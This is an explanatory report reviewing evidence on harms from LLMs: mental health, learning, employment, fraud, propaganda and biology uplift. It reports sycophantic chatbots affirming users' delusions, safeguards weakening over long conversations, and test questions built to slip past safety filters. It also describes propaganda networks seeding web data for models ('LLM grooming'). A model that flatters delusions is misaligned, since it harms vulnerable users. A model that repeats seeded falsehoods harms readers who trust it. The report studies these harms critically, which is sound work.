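### Starting an illness or worsening one

In both scripted tests and real conversations, chatbots often respond well to someone in crisis and sometimes respond very badly. ChatGPT offered at least one crisis resource in 88% of the institute's tests on suicide and self-harm, while the chatbots in the 19 logs discouraged self-harm or suggested help in only 56% of cases. The institute tested newer models, mostly with prepared messages, whereas the people in the logs had often been talking to the chatbot for weeks. Long conversations may weaken a model's safeguards, so tests should cover late messages as well as early ones.

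The evidence that chatbots can make an existing illness worse is stronger than the evidence that they can cause one. All the patients in the Danish study were already in psychiatric care, so their doctors had some idea of how ill they had been before. The mechanism is also plausible, since therapists try to help people with delusions test their beliefs against reality, while a sycophantic chatbot affirms them. But the evidence lacks a comparison with similar patients who didn't use a chatbot, which is needed because some people's delusions would have worsened anyway.

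It is much less certain whether a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic. One of Moore and colleagues' participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Without this person's psychiatric history, nobody can tell whether they were healthy beforehand. Psychosis often develops over months, and early signs include sleeping badly and withdrawing from friends. Someone in that state may well spend the night talking to a chatbot, so heavy use could be the first visible symptom rather than the cause.

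The content of a delusion doesn't show what caused it. In 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that a machine was controlling them through invisible wires, and nobody concludes that electricity made them ill. People draw the content of their delusions from whatever is around them. But a chatbot, unlike an electrical machine, can answer the patient and may tell him that he is right, which is an important difference.

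Psychotic disorders begin in roughly 27 of every 100,000 people each year, according to a 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues, so many chatbot users will develop psychosis for the first time regardless of their chatbot use. To find out whether chatbots add to that number, researchers could ask people at their first psychiatric admission to donate their chat histories, and compare these with histories from people of the same age and background who had not become ill. A psychiatrist who didn't know which group a history came from could date the first sign of delusion and check whether the chatbot had endorsed the idea before or after the user became convinced of it.

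Warnings from doctors and safeguards for patients might prevent much of the harm if chatbots only worsen existing mental illness. If chatbots can also cause it, developers would have to change how their chatbots talk to everyone. Østergaard already urges people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious, which is sound advice in either case.

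## Learning, skills and paid work

Researchers studying learning and work can often use records that other organisations already keep, whereas those studying whether a chatbot reinforced someone's delusions need that person's chats. Schools hold exam results, payroll firms hold data on jobs and salaries, and freelance platforms list completed jobs. These organisations can share their data without an AI company's permission, which is valuable because OpenAI had reportedly become reluctant to publish unwelcome economic research. Many of the records also begin before ChatGPT's release, so they provide the baseline that studies of mental health usually lack. But the records seldom contain anything that a model wrote.

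### A trial in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a Turkish high school. The students practised problems on a topic and then took an exam on it without help. The researchers randomly assigned what help students had while practising. One group used GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was given material from teachers and instructions to offer hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

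KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reported that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group, so its lead in practice produced no clear gain in learning. These percentages are relative, so if the control group had averaged 60 out of 100, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

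Most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. They may have learned less because they skipped the work or because they copied mistakes. The comparison with GPT Tutor can't fully separate these explanations, because GPT Tutor both gave hints and had teachers' material to keep it accurate. The difference matters because newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics but can still do a student's work.

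This study establishes harm more clearly than most studies of LLMs because its control group shows how the students would probably have done without the chatbot. But the experiment covered only four sessions at one school, and the loss was in exams taken soon after practice, so it doesn't show whether the students caught up later.

### Other trials of learning and skill

In a much smaller study that attracted more attention, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written, according to a summary in *PAUSE* (2026). The team called this "cognitive debt".

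Many tools are meant to save effort, so less brain activity during a task is not an injury. The claim of harm depends on whether the effect lasted when ChatGPT users wrote without it in the last session. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that only 18 people took part in that session, and some of them had not been in the ChatGPT group. *Comment on* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026), a published critique, argues for a more conservative interpretation of the results.

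A trial at Anthropic is better evidence about skills. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The quiz result is unfavorable to Anthropic, which sells coding assistants.

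Other trials have found learning gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI. Students with AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. However, students chose how to use AI, so the more motivated ones may have been more likely to use it as a tutor.

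Purpose-built AI tutors have also done well. In a university physics course, an AI tutor designed by researchers outperformed in-class active learning, according to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026). In British schools, human tutors supervised Google's LearnLM as it helped pupils with mathematics, and they approved the vast majority of its draft messages without edits. The report on that trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), recommends following students for several months and testing them with external, standardised exams.

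The results may differ depending on whether students still do the thinking themselves, and outside a trial many don't. *Examining Variation* cites a survey of American science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

No randomized trial seems to have covered a full school year. The nearest evidence is a 2026 study, also summarised in *PAUSE*, of 3.2 million interactions with a computerised tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. The study covers real coursework, but it did not randomly assign students to use ChatGPT, so other changes in their habits could have contributed.

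### Comparing two changes

Economists have the same difficulty because ChatGPT became available to every worker at once. They often use difference-in-differences, a method that compares two changes and could also be used to estimate the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Here is an invented example of average monthly earnings on a freelance platform.

| Group | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
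|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | $200 | $202 | +$2 |
| Other freelancers | $180 | $192 | +$12 |
| Difference | $20 | $10 | −$10 |

The estimated effect is

(202 − 200) − (192 − 180) = −$10

Writers earned more than before and more than the other freelancers, but their earnings grew by $10 less. If demand for writers was already growing more slowly before ChatGPT, that trend explains some or all of the $10 difference. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups' earnings changed by similar amounts in earlier years, though this can't rule out another event that affected writers' earnings at the same time as ChatGPT.

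### Freelancers

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short projects. They took the freelancers' job histories from public profiles and compared people who offered writing, editing and proofreading with people in less affected occupations, from January 2022 to April 2023.

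After ChatGPT's release, the writers and editors got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than if they had kept pace with the other freelancers. Freelancers in the sample earned about $200 a month on average, so the loss was around $10 a month for a typical member, and more for those who relied on the platform for their living. Highly rated and experienced freelancers lost at least as much as the rest. Designers and illustrators also lost 5.2% of their earnings after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out earlier in 2022. Coincidence is less likely because the two comparisons involve different dates and different workers.

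The data cover only five months after ChatGPT's release. They also exclude people who had closed their accounts by April 2023, so the study may miss those who lost the most. The data don't include earnings from outside Upwork, so a writer who replaced an Upwork client with a better-paying one elsewhere would appear to have lost income.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most widely discussed evidence on ordinary employment comes from ADP, an American payroll company. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University first published their analysis in August 2025. The latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), follows 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026.

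The team divides occupations into five groups by their "exposure" to AI, which here means how many of a job's tasks an LLM could do or help with, not whether anyone received a model's output. The main measure comes from GPT-4's ratings of tasks. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while construction is not.

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little.

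The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. That distinction comes from Anthropic's published statistics about how people use Claude, so this part of an otherwise independent study depends on a developer's data. ADP can review the paper, but only to prevent the release of confidential information. Other researchers can't check the results against the payroll records, which are proprietary.

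Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused them.

### Interest rates and the date of the decline

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) attribute the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service to rising interest rates. The US central bank began raising rates sharply in March 2022, and advertisements for the jobs most exposed to AI peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. Almost half the fall in employment had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for large companies. Employers across the country are unlikely to have reorganised their work around a chatbot that early.

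A general hiring freeze could look as if it mainly affected young workers. Suppose an occupation employs equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. As everyone ages, the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members, while the older groups stay the same size because younger workers move up into them. In the real data, advertisements for junior and senior positions in jobs exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel.

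Iscenko and Curto Millet both work for Google, which benefits if people don't blame LLMs for unemployment. But their argument rests on job advertisements and can be checked, and academics with no such interest have found similar timing. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Frank, Sabet and colleagues report that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and stabilised after ChatGPT's release. However, they measured that risk with unemployment insurance claims, which new graduates who have never held a job generally can't make.

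In a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford team pointed out that jobs exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs, such as those in construction, which depends heavily on borrowing. But the team also conceded that, after adjusting for overall changes in hiring at each company, the decline became notable only in 2024, so the earlier losses were probably due at least partly to other causes. The later start makes AI a more plausible cause of the remaining decline, because companies had more time to adopt it, but it also means that AI could explain less of the total decline.

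*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau study, used government employment records by industry and state. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker estimates that interest rates and other monetary policy shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring fell immediately after the release, which is consistent with an effect of ChatGPT, but it is unclear how employers could have reacted so fast.

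### The pandemic, education and the choice of data

Employment in exposed jobs was unusually strong early in the COVID-19 pandemic, so a later decline could just be a return to normal. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022. The remaining 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. A return to normal can't explain those 17 points, though some other lasting change could.

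The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for other differences between them. It covers workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (weak evidence) |
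| All three | −8.0 (could be due to chance) |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. If school closures left graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates fell for other reasons, the adjusted figure is the better guide to AI's effect. But LLMs are especially good at what universities teach, so some occupations may be exposed to AI largely because they are graduate jobs. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the team wants to measure.

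ADP's customers aren't typical of American employers either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on finance, information and professional services. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, and changes in how the bureau weights its survey may explain some of the disagreement. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country.

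### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

All these studies infer AI's influence from the type of job. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead identified which workers used it. In late 2024, they worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours.

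Workers who used chatbots earned 4% to 9% more than comparable workers who didn't, but that gap predated ChatGPT. When the researchers compared changes in earnings and hours instead of levels, they found effects close to zero and could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or reported saving more than an hour a day. When asked, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

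Young people's employment in several exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Between October 2022 and December 2024, early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points. The largest chatbot effect compatible with the data would explain only 0.14 points of that decline.

The Danish study measures adoption far better than the American ones, but its method can miss losses that spread beyond the adopters. A company may stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI later. A freelance writer loses work when clients adopt ChatGPT, whether or not the writer does. Humlum and Vestergaard consider such effects small, partly because almost no non-users reported a change in earnings. But everyone in their survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations, so it excluded people who had failed to get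 one. Their data also end in December 2024, and the adjusted American decline first became notable that year.

French data from October 2026 show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that total employment did not differ significantly between companies reporting heavy AI use and other companies.

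Chatbots may also have helped some Danish workers move to better jobs. Users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. Alternatively, people who move to better jobs may be more inclined to try new tools, although users had not been changing occupation more often than non-users before the release.

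### Official figures from 2026

If LLMs were shutting graduates out of work, one might expect graduate unemployment to rise. The rate for new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), which used the government's household survey, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment also hadn't risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed didn't change the result.

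This is consistent with the payroll data. In the ADP sample, growth in jobs less exposed to AI offset most of the losses among 22- to 25-year-olds, so their total employment fell by only about 2%. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a waiter still counts as employed. The harm, if there is any, may therefore be that young people take worse jobs, which unemployment figures don't measure.

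The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes another argument against blaming AI: unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. This is good evidence that the job market is weak for other reasons as well. It is less conclusive about AI, because graduates who move into other work compete with people already looking for it.

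### When lost income counts as harm

Even if LLMs had caused every loss in these studies, people could disagree about whether the losses are harm. One view is that they clearly are, because a copywriter whose clients switch to ChatGPT ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. The losses can also last. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned less than other graduates for up to ten years. Someone who never gets a first job as a programmer may miss the experience that makes older programmers hard to replace.

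The other answer is that this is ordinary economic change. The client saves part of what the copywriter loses, and nobody has a right to keep a customer who finds something cheaper. Few people would say that refrigerators injured ice sellers, though they ruined the ice trade. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the spread of information technology eventually led to strong growth in employment and real wages, though some workers gained more than others. On this view, listing a lost contract beside a poisoning is misleading, because a lost contract, unlike a poisoning, may leave society richer.

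The first answer is better for measurement. Gains to clients don't compensate the copywriter, and a study that reported only the net effect would hide the loss. The second is better for deciding whether a developer did anything wrong, since every useful tool takes work from somebody. Governments usually respond to such losses with unemployment benefits and retraining, not lawsuits against the inventor. The developer's responsibility is greater if it trained the model on the copywriter's own work without permission, or misled employers about what the model could do. Contracts, training records and sales material could establish either of these, but payroll data can't.

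## Propaganda, fraud and help with weapons

Nobody records the misuse of LLMs the way schools record exam results or employers record pay. People who use an LLM to cheat or deceive others try to hide it, and their victims seldom know whether a person or a program wrote the message they received. The clearest evidence is in the developer's logs of what these users typed, so most public accounts of misuse are reports by AI companies about their own products.

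### What companies' threat reports contain

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is a series of case studies that describe who seemed to be behind a group of accounts, what they did with ChatGPT and what came of it. One case is a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. Some of its workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. A chatbot presented as a receptionist greeted the targets, and scammers then pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks", using ChatGPT to write and translate the messages.

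Few outside studies come close to identifying who is behind the misuse. Logs can also show what a user does after a model refuses a request. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

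The evidence about victims is much weaker. OpenAI thinks the romance scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main source is what the scammers typed, and it says it can't verify their claims. Outsiders can't read the logs, see how OpenAI linked the accounts or find out how many similar groups it missed. A single company's logs may also hold only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the groups it bans increasingly seem to use several companies' models.

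Outsiders can check some of the public traces, such as websites and social media posts. In one case, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims, and impersonated the FBI's complaint centre. The FBI has issued its own warning about the scheme, which is independent evidence that the fraud existed. The warning doesn't show how much ChatGPT contributed to the fraud. According to OpenAI, the scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages.

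OpenAI also concludes that AI-written content was not in itself the decisive factor in how far these campaigns spread. Some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, apparently because more popular accounts had posted the widely viewed ones. OpenAI benefits from this conclusion, but the comparison is sensible because the same model wrote both kinds of post. However, the comparison covers only how many people saw each post, and an LLM may matter more by letting a small team write many more posts.

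### What fraud statistics can separate

Police statistics are based on victims' reports, so they don't depend on AI companies. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints about internet crime, mostly from Americans. It is the first edition with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Of just over a million complaints, 22,364 were "AI related". The table compares the losses in those complaints with all reported losses.

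| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar frauds | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

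A complaint counts as AI related if it contains any reference to AI. That includes cloned voices and fake videos, which don't require an LLM. It could also include a fake "AI trading" scheme whose promoters didn't use an LLM. But someone who receives a fluent email from a false supplier can't know whether an LLM wrote it, which may be why the share for business email fraud is so low.

These errors are large enough to make the 4.3% a poor measure of LLM fraud. If half of those losses involved an LLM and victims always noticed it, the true share would be about 2%. If every labelled case involved an LLM but victims noticed it only one time in ten, the share would be 43%. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would be the same if most of the fraudsters had used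 no AI.

The trend in reported losses doesn't isolate the effect of LLMs either. Losses grew about 2.5-fold between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. They then doubled to $20.9 billion by 2025. To separate the effect of LLMs, police would need to match evidence from the criminals, such as computers seized from a scam centre, to individual victims.

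### An experiment with phishing emails

To test whether people fall for machine-written messages, Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails, which try to lure people into clicking a link, to 101 volunteers in four groups. About 12% of those who received ordinary, impersonal emails clicked. The figure was 54% for emails that human experts tailored to the recipient, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote on its own, and 56% when a person helped the system.

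With about 25 people in each group, the gap between tailored and impersonal emails is too large to be due to chance. The tie between the AI system and the experts is much less certain, because the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The comparison with impersonal emails also measures the effect of tailoring, which human criminals could already do. An LLM mainly makes tailoring faster. If an expert needs half an hour for each email and a program needs almost no time, criminals can tailor messages to people who were not worth the effort before.

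In the experiment, a language model wrote messages, people received them, and some clicked on the link. Nobody lost money, and many people who click on a link would still stop before typing in a password.

### Machine-written propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six articles from covert campaigns probably backed by Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the same subjects. They then asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

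Among people who had read no article on a subject, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 43.5% of those who had read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who had read the original propaganda. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles never made the intended claim. When these were excluded, agreement among GPT-3's readers rose to 45.6%, which was no longer significantly lower than among readers of the original. When the researchers also improved GPT-3's instructions and counted only the most persuasive article on each subject, agreement reached 52.7%. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the most persuasive articles using the same answers they then averaged, so some articles will have been chosen partly by chance.

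The survey took place in December 2021 with a model that is now very old, so it probably understates what a current model can do. But it may overstate the danger in other ways. Participants had to read the articles, whereas most people scroll past most of what they see online. They also gave their opinions straight afterwards, on subjects many had probably never thought about, so their agreement might have faded within days.

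Field evidence is rare because propagandists don't announce when they start using an LLM. An exception is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian-linked operation. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) downloaded the site's articles before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. Until September 20, 2023, the site copied stories almost word for word from other outlets. From then on it published rewritten versions, and its operators failed to remove some of the model's notes. One note mentioned GPT-3, and others described the slant the operators had requested.

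The team could therefore compare the same operation before and after it adopted an LLM.

| Measure | Result after the switch |
|---|---|
| Articles per day | 2.4 times as many |
| Variety of topics | About 50% higher on a statistical index |
| Persuasiveness | Slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance |
| Credibility of the site | No significant difference |

The first comparison uses the site's busier months as the baseline, because output had dropped in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. For the last two measures, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after.

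Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring more staff. The LLM is still a plausible cause of most of the increase, because it let the site draw on ordinary news outlets and Russian-language sources and add the slant automatically.

But more articles don't necessarily mean more readers. The operation's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media, including members of the US Congress. That story was one of more than a dozen carefully crafted fabrications, whereas the rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine. The study therefore measures how an LLM changed production, and the effect on what Americans believed remains unknown.

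### Whether Russia has seeded the chatbots

Propagandists might also reach people through chatbots by filling the web with false claims for models to learn from or find in a search, which researchers call "LLM grooming". The network most suspected of this is Pravda, about 150 websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

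A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, announced that chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. It had tested ten chatbots on 15 claims, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. On one day in April 2025, the researchers typed 13 questions into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each in both Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 replies, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. Only four replies used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

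The studies differed in their chatbots and questions, and perhaps in what they counted. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and of counting replies that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions or its scoring rules, so nobody outside the company could resolve the dispute by rescoring the replies. The 5% figure is also uncertain, because it rests on only 13 questions and Gemini alone gave about two-thirds of the replies that supported a false claim.

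The two sides also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search finds mostly unreliable ones. All 34 links appeared in replies to narrow questions that either closely matched Pravda stories or were taken from NewsGuard's set. None appeared in replies to three questions about well-known falsehoods, although the Pravda network repeats those falsehoods too. If the network had distorted the models in general, one would expect its influence to show in those replies as well.

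This is good evidence against a broad effect, but seeding and data voids can work together, because propaganda is easiest to seed on subjects with little other coverage. Lawfare argues that both play a part. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target such gaps, but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media have covered the subject. A link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot found the page through a live search. A search filter could then remove the page, but a falsehood the model had learned in training would be harder to remove.

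Both audits asked about claims that the researchers already knew to be false. Most users never ask about such claims, like the one about secret laboratories in Armenia, so the rate in ordinary conversations must be far lower than either figure.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

The most serious fear about misuse is that an LLM could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. No attack of that kind is known, so researchers can study only whether LLMs improve the relevant skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest such trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The participants used safe materials to work on basic tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone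 or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core set of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

In relative terms, the data are compatible with anything from a 76% fall in the success rate to a rise by a factor of 2.6. The trial therefore makes a tripling unlikely but can't rule out a doubling. When the researchers planned the trial, they expected roughly a doubling, from about 19% without LLMs to 40% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

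The result is more informative in percentage points. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the effect between about 10 points worse and 7 points better. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that LLMs would raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, and a gain of 15 points is hard to reconcile with the data. The ratio matters more for a rare catastrophe, however, because doubling the number of people able to carry out an attack could double the danger even if the number remains tiny.

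Other results suggest that LLMs may have helped modestly. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, people with LLMs were more likely to reach the step than people without them. Of those with LLMs, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

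Tests on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, much as they did in the Oxford trial of medical advice. Accuracy on computer tasks is evidently a poor guide to what a beginner can do in practical work, so neither study can replace the other.

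Models have become more capable since the laboratory trial ended in August 2025. But some developers have also added stricter filters for dangerous biology requests, which would make the public versions less useful to an attacker than the unfiltered ones in the trial. No published laboratory trial has measured the combined effect of these two changes. The trial also supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and it did not include people with real training, who might benefit more from a model.

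The study was also not fully independent. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped pay for it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Employees of several AI companies helped design and run it. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the team registered its main analysis in advance, which limits how much anyone could have influenced the result.

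### The questions about poisons

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had found hundreds of users asking ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025 (summarised in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). People familiar with the matter said experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. It had banned the users but, according to the newspaper, had not told the authorities.

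If the account is right, it establishes output and exposure, because these seem to have been real users rather than testers. It contains no sign that anyone acted on an answer. Hundreds of people would have been about one in a million of ChatGPT's users at the time, and some may have been novelists, students or just curious. The biology trial offers little reassurance about these users, because using a poison can take far less skill than producing a virus.

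Even when someone acts on a chatbot's advice, the advice may have made no difference. Pearl mentions a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, had asked a chatbot how to adapt motorcycles that they then used in an attack. He points out that a good book on the subject would probably have helped them too.

The public learned about the questions on poisons a year late, from current and former employees and others who spoke to a newspaper. OpenAI says it refers such conversations to the police when it considers the danger credible. Only someone with access to the conversations could check whether it judged these cases correctly.
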